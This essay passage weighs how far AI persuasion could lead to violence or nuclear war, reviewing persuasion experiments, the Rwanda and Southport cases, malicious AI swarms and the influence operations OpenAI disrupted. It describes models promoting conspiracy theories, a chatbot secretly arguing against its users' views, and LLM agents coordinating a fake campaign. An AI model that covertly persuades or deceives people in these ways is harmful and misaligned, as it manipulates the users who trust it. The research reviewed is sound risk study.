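If fitting a message to its recipient adds so little, something else must explain why models persuade so well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three experiments, people gave their opinion on a British policy question, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and gave their opinion again. Nobody told them whether they were writing to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

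| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The human debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense. The best performers could win £1,000. For the coaching, debaters spent another eight hours studying what the AI would have written in their place. No individual human was reliably better than the AI.

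The models' advantage came from the amount they wrote. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. An attacker who spreads short messages through a chat app would lose most of this advantage, but could still talk to thousands of people at once, about as persuasively as a champion debater.

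The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate lying by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the damage. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote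 the theories.

Those safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and having a second model choose the most persuasive. That made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. The second model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had recorded how opinions changed. Few attackers have such a collection, and the researchers who ran the 2026 experiments have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train a similar model.

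### The case that mass persuasion is hard

Simon and Altay argue that persuading large numbers of people is difficult whatever the tool. They cite a 2017 review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People adjust their beliefs a little when they learn something new but seldom change sides. They rely on a few sources they trust, and the people most likely to believe a falsehood are often already looking for it.

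On this view, better forgeries and lies better tailored to their recipients change little, because misinformation was never scarce. A real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people. The main obstacle is getting people's attention, and AI does not make it cheaper to place an advertisement in front of them. Simon and Altay add that people often dislike messages that are too obviously personalized.

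Results from 2026 weaken parts of this case. Simon and Altay wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, have since found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla had earlier helped to show how little campaigns achieve. Simon and Altay also suggested that models might persuade best when the evidence was on their side, but the findings of Costello and colleagues fit poorly with that.

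Cost has also become a weaker objection. Simon, writing in September 2026, accepted that AI is persuasive and cited an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who nevertheless thought traditional campaigning much easier to expand. Traditional campaigning could be easier to expand even if it costs more per voter, because a chatbot may run out of people willing to talk to it.

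The objections about attention and personalisation have held up better. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, advertisers spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, and the Democrats won easily. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from within their own circles. The election result does not show that the advertisements had no effect, since nobody knows how people would have voted without them, and some covert campaigns may have gone undetected. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has yet detected a large effect there.

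### Paid participants and people scrolling

In most of these experiments, researchers pay people to read a message or hold a conversation. The participants know they are in a study, have set the time aside, and have no other posts to distract them. Someone scrolling through social media can ignore a message after a few words.

Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, sent more than 3 million texts before the midterms and got about 35,000 conversations with its AI agents, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is a little over 1%. If each conversation had moved opinion by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift over everyone who got a text would have been about 0.15 points. This is probably an overestimate, because many who answered may have written only a line or two.

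Fitting a message to its recipient may help most by getting their attention. A text that mentions your street might be no more convincing than a general one, but you might be more likely to open it. If fitting the first line doubled the share of people who answered, it would double the total effect even if the argument were no more convincing. Experiments that pay everyone to take part cannot detect this. The small gains they report are good evidence of how well fitted arguments convince people who are already listening, but only weak evidence of how many people would listen.

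An attacker might try to avoid the problem by influencing people through a chatbot they already use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

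A likely reason the first method was weak is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the secret persuader had few chances to speak and had to keep each attempt inconspicuous. A subject that people raise every day, such as their health or a local crime, might give it more chances. Secrecy itself was probably not the cause, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it 6.83 points less persuasive, because they argued back more and found it colder and more manipulative.

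The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is a serious limitation for someone trying to change how a country votes next year, but it matters much less to someone who only needs people to be angry for one night.

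### From an opinion to an act

People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy, such as by moving from 40 to 53 on a scale about taxation, and nobody will ask them to act on their new opinion. People who hurt somebody risk injury, prison and their family's contempt, and most people have strong moral objections to hurting others that no experiment on persuasion has tried to overcome.

Even for harmless acts, a change in someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI could get people to sign petitions and give money. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not necessarily the ones that got people to act, and providing a lot of information was less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions. A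 model that is better at changing opinions may therefore be no better at getting people to act.

The most impressive result on behaviour comes from the fourth of the 2026 experiments, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. A few pence for a cause that nearly everybody approves of is also a small thing to ask. Costello and colleagues found that people who had just heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory believed it more, but hardly changed what they wrote in mock social media posts.

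These results are averages over thousands of people, most of whom would never attack anyone. We can infer little from them about the rare person who is already close to violence, and no ethics committee would let researchers test whether a chatbot could push him closer to it.

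## How false messages lead to violence

Someone who wants a riot needs only a few people who will attack and others who will gather around them before the police can respond.

### Incitement, hate speech and rumour

Incitement means urging others to commit violence or another crime. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, and may not call for any action. A rumour is a claim that people pass on without knowing whether it is true. In the invented case of the missing child, a post that calls the other community vermin is hate speech, and a message that someone saw the child in a certain baker's van is a rumour. A message telling people to meet at the bakery at nine and burn it down is incitement.

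Laws differ on what speech a government may punish. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. American courts protect far more speech. Since the Supreme Court decided *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, governments in the United States can punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

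The rumour about the baker could be the most dangerous of the three messages, but it might break neither rule because it contains no insult and no instruction. A moderator or an AI model's safeguards may therefore not block it. Many of the people who forward it want to protect children.

### From a message to a mob

The rumour leads to a fire only if people also see a threat to themselves or their families, which lets them think of an attack as self-defence. They need a target they can find, such as a named man or a particular shop, and a place and time to gather. Most of them also have to expect that others will come and that the police will not stop them, because someone who turns up alone is likely to get hurt or arrested. According to a review for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, people seldom accept such risks unless they are very frightened or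 angry, feel justified and see no peaceful alternative.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that one of two almost identical crowds can riot while the other does not, because people's willingness to join depends on how many others already have. In his example, each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs no others, one needs one, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person throws a stone, the second joins because one person is rioting, the third joins because two are, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, nobody joins the first person and the riot ends there.

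A false message could set off the full riot in the second crowd by making everybody believe that one more person had joined than really had. One person throwing a stone would then look like two, so both of those waiting for two would join, and the riot would again grow to 100. Promises to come, posted from fake accounts, could have the same effect on people deciding at home whether to go out. Once people arrive, they can see how many others are really there, so fake supporters probably matter most for getting the first real ones to the square.

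In May 2016, Russian operatives posing as Americans on Facebook advertised two opposing rallies for the same hour outside an Islamic centre in Houston. A few dozen people came and shouted at each other across the street, but there was no serious violence.

A false message can lead to violence even if very few readers act on it. If a million people see a message and one in 100,000 attacks somebody, there are ten attackers. The largest persuasion experiment had about 77,000 participants, so it would on average include fewer than one such person. A message could therefore look harmless in every test and still lead to ten attacks.

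However, ten attackers spread over a large country would commit ten separate crimes, while ten in one street might start a riot. Some of them might also have attacked someone without the message, and the rate of one in 100,000 is invented. Better evidence comes from studies that compare similar places that received different amounts of the same message.

### Radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government led a campaign that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many moderate Hutus. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Its presenters described the killing as self-defence and made clear that the government would not punish those who took part.

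Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect on the violence. Rwanda's many hills block radio signals, so one village might receive RTLM clearly while a similar village behind a ridge could not. He used transmitter data and software that models how signals travel to estimate reception in each village, then compared it with the number of people there who were later prosecuted for violent crimes during the genocide. The records covered about 77,000 people whom prosecutors linked to militias and other organised groups, and 432,000 who had acted outside such groups.

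Participation in the genocide was 12 to 13% higher for each standard deviation increase in RTLM reception, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much reception typically varied between villages. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the effect probably came from what RTLM broadcast rather than from good reception itself. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

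More people also joined militias in a village when its neighbours had good reception. This indirect effect accounts for about 16,000 militia members and the direct effect for about 6,000, which together make up 29% of everyone in the militia category. By subtraction, RTLM accounts for about 29,000 of the other participants, or only 7%. The indirect effect fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders who took up the station's message and recruited people face to face.

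RTLM broadcast the same words to everybody. It needed no data about its listeners, who mostly knew already which of their neighbours were Tutsi.

The estimate is based on who could receive the station, which is an imperfect guide to who listened. A villager with good reception might not own a radio, and one with poor reception might hear the broadcasts at a market in the next village. Yanagizawa-Drott also counted people prosecuted rather than deaths, so his result does not mean that RTLM caused 10% of the killing. Militias probably did most of the killing, though they were a small minority of the participants.

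The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, thinks the radio station RTLM directly set off only a limited number of attacks and mainly encouraged and coordinated people who already had power. Good Authority's *rhetoric and violence in the rwandan genocide ii* quotes his argument that the messages became significant only in "a broader context of violence", and notes that an estimate of RTLM's average effect cannot disprove it. That seems right, because Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages during a genocide, so his figures are a poor guide to what RTLM could have done in a country at peace.

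### Facebook in Germany and Myanmar

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in peacetime Germany. They measured weekly anti-refugee talk using posts on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party. When there was a lot of it, attacks rose more in towns where many people used social media than in otherwise similar towns where few did.

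A shocking news story might have caused both the posts and the attacks. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at periods when Facebook or a town's internet connection failed, and found that the link between posts and attacks weakened or disappeared. Such failures have nothing to do with refugees, so the finding is good evidence that social media helped turn hostility into attacks. It is weaker evidence that false messages did so, because many of the posts gave opinions or discussed real events.

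Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh from August 2017. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2018 that the country's top generals should face investigation and prosecution for genocide. They called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet, and criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. But they did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, and wanted that question examined independently.

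### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north-west of England. The police did not name him at first because of his age. A false name soon spread online, with the claim that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The next evening a crowd attacked police outside Southport's mosque, and riots followed in other towns for about a week.

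Inventing a name does not require AI. According to *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), the false information first appeared on Channel3Now, a website that used AI to turn material from social media into news stories. The site was set up through a service that offers AI-written content to people who want a passive income, and its stories seem to have received almost no human review. Journalists have traced the name to a post on X that afternoon, so the site may have copied it. If so, AI helped make the rumour look like news but did not start it. The site's owners apparently wanted advertising money, which would make them reckless, like the trader who knowingly risks a crash, but not malicious users of AI.

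Some AI-made pictures showed white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims, and some AI-made songs urged Britons to "hunt down" people they associated with the killer. The songs look like incitement, but no public evidence shows that anybody rioted because of them, and the false name had already given people a reason to gather. The first riot would probably have happened without the pictures, though they may have helped keep people angry in the following days.

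Stockwell, a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counts at least 14 later crises in which AI tools added to confusion, conspiracy theories or real harm. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, X's chatbot Grok identified an uninvolved person as the confirmed killer. Nobody seems to have intended the error, but it could have given a mob a named target. A malicious person might try to cause a similar mistake by planting posts for chatbots to repeat.

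### Anti-Muslim images in India

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* examines 1,326 AI-made images and videos that 297 accounts posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Some depict Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. Others illustrate "Rail Jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslims are sabotaging the railways, or show violence in the charming style of Japanese animated films. Such posts became much more common from mid-2024, as image generators became easier to use.

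The posts drew about 24.5 million views, nearly all on X. The Center did not measure violence or compare places with more and less exposure to the posts. It also chose accounts with large followings and a record of hateful posts, so its figures do not measure how common these images are in India as a whole. Hindu nationalist news outlets with existing audiences also spread some of the images.

Mobs in India have killed people over false messages made without AI. In 2017 and 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and crowds beat at least two dozen people to death, many of them strangers passing through a village. Image generators have made hateful pictures cheaper to produce and more varied, but nobody has shown that this has led to more attacks.

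### Automated crowds

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Such a swarm is more independent than fifty fake accounts run by a person who uses a chatbot to write the posts but makes all the decisions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of such swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

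Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text at about the same time, which helped platforms detect them. In a swarm, one account might play a worried mother, another a shopkeeper who thinks he saw something, and a third a sceptic who is slowly persuaded. The agents could divide these roles among themselves and drop a version of the story that got little response. Schroeder and colleagues fear that a swarm would make a view seem widespread when hardly any real person held it, and that many people would then adopt it, because they are guided more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence. They say this may happen, depending partly on how platforms respond. In Granovetter's square, a swarm would make each person believe that others were about to join.

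*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate in this way. The researchers, mostly at the University of Southern California, built an imitation of X with 50 accounts, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3. Ten accounts had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's views and half against.

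The researchers ran the simulation three times in each of three settings. In the simplest, they gave the campaign accounts only their goal. In the next, they also told the accounts which others were on their team. In the most organised, the accounts also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another program combined into a plan.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
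|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign accounts' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign accounts' own posts (1 is the maximum) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary accounts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary accounts per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

When the agents were told who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as closely as when they planned together. One explained that it was repeating a post because several teammates had already done so. It is less clear how spontaneous this was, because Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but report in their appendix that the prompt naming the teammates included explicit instructions to coordinate.

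Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that automated campaigns are already technically possible. The study gives good evidence that agents can coordinate, and the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face break-in did so on a much larger scale. Its evidence for influence is weak because the audience was also software. A language model playing a voter may repeat a hashtag more readily than a real voter would, and repeating a hashtag does not show that someone would commit violence. The campaign's posts were also more alike than those of ordinary accounts, which scored only about 0.6 for similarity, so a platform looking for copied messages might have noticed the campaign quickly.

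A swarm that adapts to its audience would probably get better at attracting attention than at causing violence. It could learn within minutes which wording people share. But if one reader in 100,000 attacks somebody, a million readers would produce only ten attacks for it to learn from. Those attacks might come days later, with no indication of which message each attacker had seen.

### What real operations have achieved

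Recent influence operations have relied more on people than this. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and less often to generate fake material. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news report about one of these events led a far-right member of the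 European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

In Bolivia, the campaign came closer to provoking unrest. During antigovernment protests in May 2026, the operators spread a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*. The rumour was well chosen because it described a threat to every household in an already tense city. The government denied it, and no public report links it to any violence. The operators' own accounts of their success are unreliable because they asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

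OpenAI gave the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 for impact, the highest score of any operation it has disrupted. A 6 means that an operation led to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's earlier article *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. None of the five operations in that article scored above 2.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of political comments, but Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports little evidence that the comments attracted much engagement. OpenAI found that placing stories in established media generally reached more people than using fake social media accounts. A China-linked campaign against American data centres also used fake accounts, and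 OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

Fake accounts had the same problem before generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues point out that in the 2016 Twitter operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome some of the limits of human-run operations. So far, fake accounts still seem to need a real newspaper or politician to repeat their story. But OpenAI mainly sees campaigns that use its own models.

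### Removing messages, correcting them and banning accounts

Platforms can remove posts that incite violence, but often don't. Of the 187 Indian posts reported to them, they had removed one by the time the Center published its findings. The German evidence suggests that faster removal could prevent some attacks, since the link between posts and attacks weakened during internet outages. But an outage blocks everything, whereas a moderator has to find the dangerous post among millions, and the rumour about the baker might not break any of the platform's rules.

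WhatsApp could not read its users' encrypted messages, so in 2018, after the killings in India, it began limiting users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. This slows every rumour, true or false, without anyone having to judge it. An AI system that writes a new message for each recipient would avoid the limit because it forwards nothing, though the sender would still need many accounts. For someone trying to start a riot, avoiding the limit could matter more than the small gain in persuasion from individual messages.

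Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for signs of coordination, with public audits, and to offer users optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm. Neither measure requires platforms to judge what is true. However, real protesters also post in sudden bursts, so a detector strict enough to stop most swarms might silence some protesters.

Official information can help if it comes early. Stockwell recounts that a parliamentary inquiry concluded the lack of facts about the Southport suspect had "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". In May 2025 a driver hit people at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade, and the police announced within hours that they had arrested a white British man. Inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking advertising revenue, produced 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant, but no riots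 followed. The announcement may not be why there were none, since nobody died at the parade.

Facts had less effect once people were rioting. Three days after the killings, a judge allowed the media to name the teenage Southport suspect, who was born in Cardiff. Some of the worst riots came after that, including an attack on a hotel housing asylum seekers. The truth about the suspect did not calm many of the rioters, who were by then angry about immigration in general.

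Account bans are slower still. The Iranian operation had published articles for more than a year, from July 2025 to October 2026, before OpenAI's ban ended it. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut helped get the Russians caught. More careful operators could run a model on their own computers. Bans can disrupt a long campaign, but they would rarely stop someone who needs an account for only one night.

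### Elites, grievances and armed groups

Many researchers think messages matter less than other causes of violence. The Social Science Research Council's review finds that false information does not necessarily cause political violence by itself, but that it becomes more dangerous when politics has set groups against each other, when people fear losing status and when politicians use violent language.

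The cases support this view. Rwanda had militias down to the village level and a government that encouraged people to kill. In Myanmar the army drove out the Rohingya. In Britain the government wanted the riots to stop. The police arrested more than 1,000 people, courts jailed some of them within days, and nobody died. Who had weapons and whether the state wanted violence explain much more of the difference between these outcomes than what people read or heard.

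This is a strong objection to the idea that an outsider with a laptop could start mass killing in a stable country. It is weaker where armed groups and hatred already exist, and an attacker can choose such a place. The broadcasts in Rwanda still seem to have had an effect, especially on the militias and partly through a small number of local organisers. An attacker might therefore try to deceive a few hundred militia leaders rather than a million ordinary recipients, perhaps with the cloned voice of a commander. Deceiving just one leader could bring out many armed men. No publicly documented case of this has led to mass violence.

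The attackers may be the people in power. Schroeder and colleagues consider domestic politicians and parties major sources of disinformation, and say both may be unwilling to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. A government that wanted violence could send messages through its own media and order the police to stand aside. AI might save such a government some work but would probably help it only a little, since the radio station RTLM needed only a few presenters and transmitters to incite violence in Rwanda.

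## Whether an AI-provoked nuclear war could end humanity

Incitement has helped to kill hundreds of thousands of people in a single country. A nuclear war could kill billions, most of them far from any explosion, so provoking one is the most direct way for an attack using AI to threaten humanity as a whole. The argument that such an attack could end humanity has four premises.

1. An attack with AI leads a state to use nuclear weapons.
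2. The first use grows into an exchange between large arsenals.
3. That exchange causes a global famine.
4. The famine kills everyone, or leaves survivors who never recover.

Malicious use of AI could most plausibly provoke a nuclear war during a conventional war or severe crisis, when leaders confronted with a forgery or an intrusion already expect the worst. No known attack of this kind has led to the use of nuclear weapons, but nobody can rule out that one could.

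### Whether a limited strike would stay limited

No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody knows how one would develop. Suppose a forged recording convinces a government that its neighbour is about to attack, and it destroys one of the neighbour's airfields with a single nuclear weapon. Both countries would still have nearly all their cities, and each could lose them if the war continued. The victim could retaliate with conventional bombs, or with one nuclear weapon against a similar target, and then offer a ceasefire. Other governments would press both sides to accept. If somebody exposed the forgery, both governments could blame the forger, which might let them stop fighting without seeming to surrender.

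But the victim might reasonably doubt that story, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to invent it. Officers watching a radar cannot tell whether five incoming missiles are the whole attack or the start of a larger one. If the early strikes hit command posts, a leader who wants a ceasefire may be unable to reach his own forces, or may be dead. A state that keeps its missiles at known bases may feel it must fire them before they are destroyed.

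In 1983 the Pentagon ran a war game called Proud Prophet, in which American officials played out a conflict with the Soviet Union. The strategist Paul Bracken later wrote that limited nuclear strikes failed to stop the fighting and that the game ended in a full exchange with half a billion dead. The game is a warning but a weak guide to what real leaders would do, because the players risked nothing and Americans had to guess how the Soviet side would react.

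The size of the arsenals also limits how far a war can grow. The United States and Russia hold about nine tenths of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads, according to figures in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes. India and Pakistan have a few hundred between them. Unless another nuclear power joined in, they would run out of weapons long before their war reached the scale that the second premise requires. Yet an attacker would probably find them easier to provoke than the United States and Russia, because missiles would take only minutes to cross their border and they cannot wait as safely for better evidence.

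Even a war between the largest powers might use only part of their arsenals. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, proposes four wars for researchers to model, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It considers a state more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, but stresses that the number would depend on what each side chose to do.

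### How soot could cause a famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires. If there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, whose hot air rises in a tall column and carries soot with it. Rain and other processes soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. The black particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, which lifts them higher. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls. Scientists call the most severe form of this cooling a nuclear winter.

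Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere in this way and lasted for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, while the smallest war in the best-known famine study puts in 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much. The fires therefore support the claim that smoke can rise this way, but they don't show how much soot a war would produce.

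Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published that study in 2022. They fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries and estimated how much food each country would have left. In the table, a 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Power of each (kilotons) | People killed directly | People without food at the end of the second year |
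|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war in which weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. Average temperatures in farming regions fall by up to 1.5°C after the smallest war and 14.8°C after the largest. Crops provide 7% fewer calories over the first five years after the smallest war, and about 90% fewer in the third and fourth years after the largest.

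These death estimates depend heavily on how people behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assumed that within each country, as many people as possible get just enough food to live on and the rest get none. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people worldwide shared it fairly, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to livestock. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row result from both the cold and the failure to share.

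*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) estimates that the largest war would kill about 6 billion people, on somewhat different assumptions. Robock and colleagues think current models probably underestimate the harm, because the models leave out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport and workers. But the 2022 calculations also leave out much that farmers could do, such as planting hardier crops or moving to warmer land.

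Deaths also do not rise in proportion to the number of weapons. The last row has nearly nine times as many weapons as the row above it, all of the same power, but only about twice as many people without food. A war that used half of the 4,400 weapons would therefore probably cause far more than half as many deaths, so the likelihood that states would hold back part of their arsenals is less reassuring than it sounds.

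### Models that find less soot

By contrast, researchers at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first nuclear weapons, found no nuclear winter in any of their simulations of a small war. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) modelled both the fires and the climate after India and Pakistan each exploded fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million in earlier studies, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removed it before it could cool the planet much.

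When Reisner and colleagues instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as earlier researchers. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what high-altitude soot would do. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the Los Alamos work with an earlier study, explains that their disagreement is about how a city burns.

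*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) tested how the amount of fuel changes the effect on climate. If the fires burn 10 kilograms of material per square metre, rain soon removes the soot and the world does not cool. If they burn 160 kilograms per square metre and a hundred such fires break out at once, the soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface. The effect on sunlight then lasts about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The low-fuel and high-fuel results could both be right for different cities, since a dense industrial district contains much more to burn than a suburb of concrete houses.

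A newer British simulation supports the climate side of the argument. According to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, a small nuclear war there would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C and Russia by about 5°C in the first year, with effects lasting about six years. The simulation does not settle the main dispute, which is how much soot the fires would lift.

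Researchers' positions in this disagreement partly correlate with who employs them. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American weapons generally doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. That is a reason to check their assumptions, though many of their opponents also have a political aim, to reduce the number of weapons. Wagman and colleagues work at one of those laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, but found that fires with heavy fuel loads can produce global cooling.

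The National Academies committee traced the uncertainty about a nuclear war's consequences from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and found it especially large for the fires and the human response. Records of past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much soot rain would wash out. Errors accumulate from one step to the next. The committee concluded that nobody can yet predict the precise consequences of any particular nuclear war. It did no modelling of its own, its remit excluded fallout, and it mostly avoided saying which studies it trusted more. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

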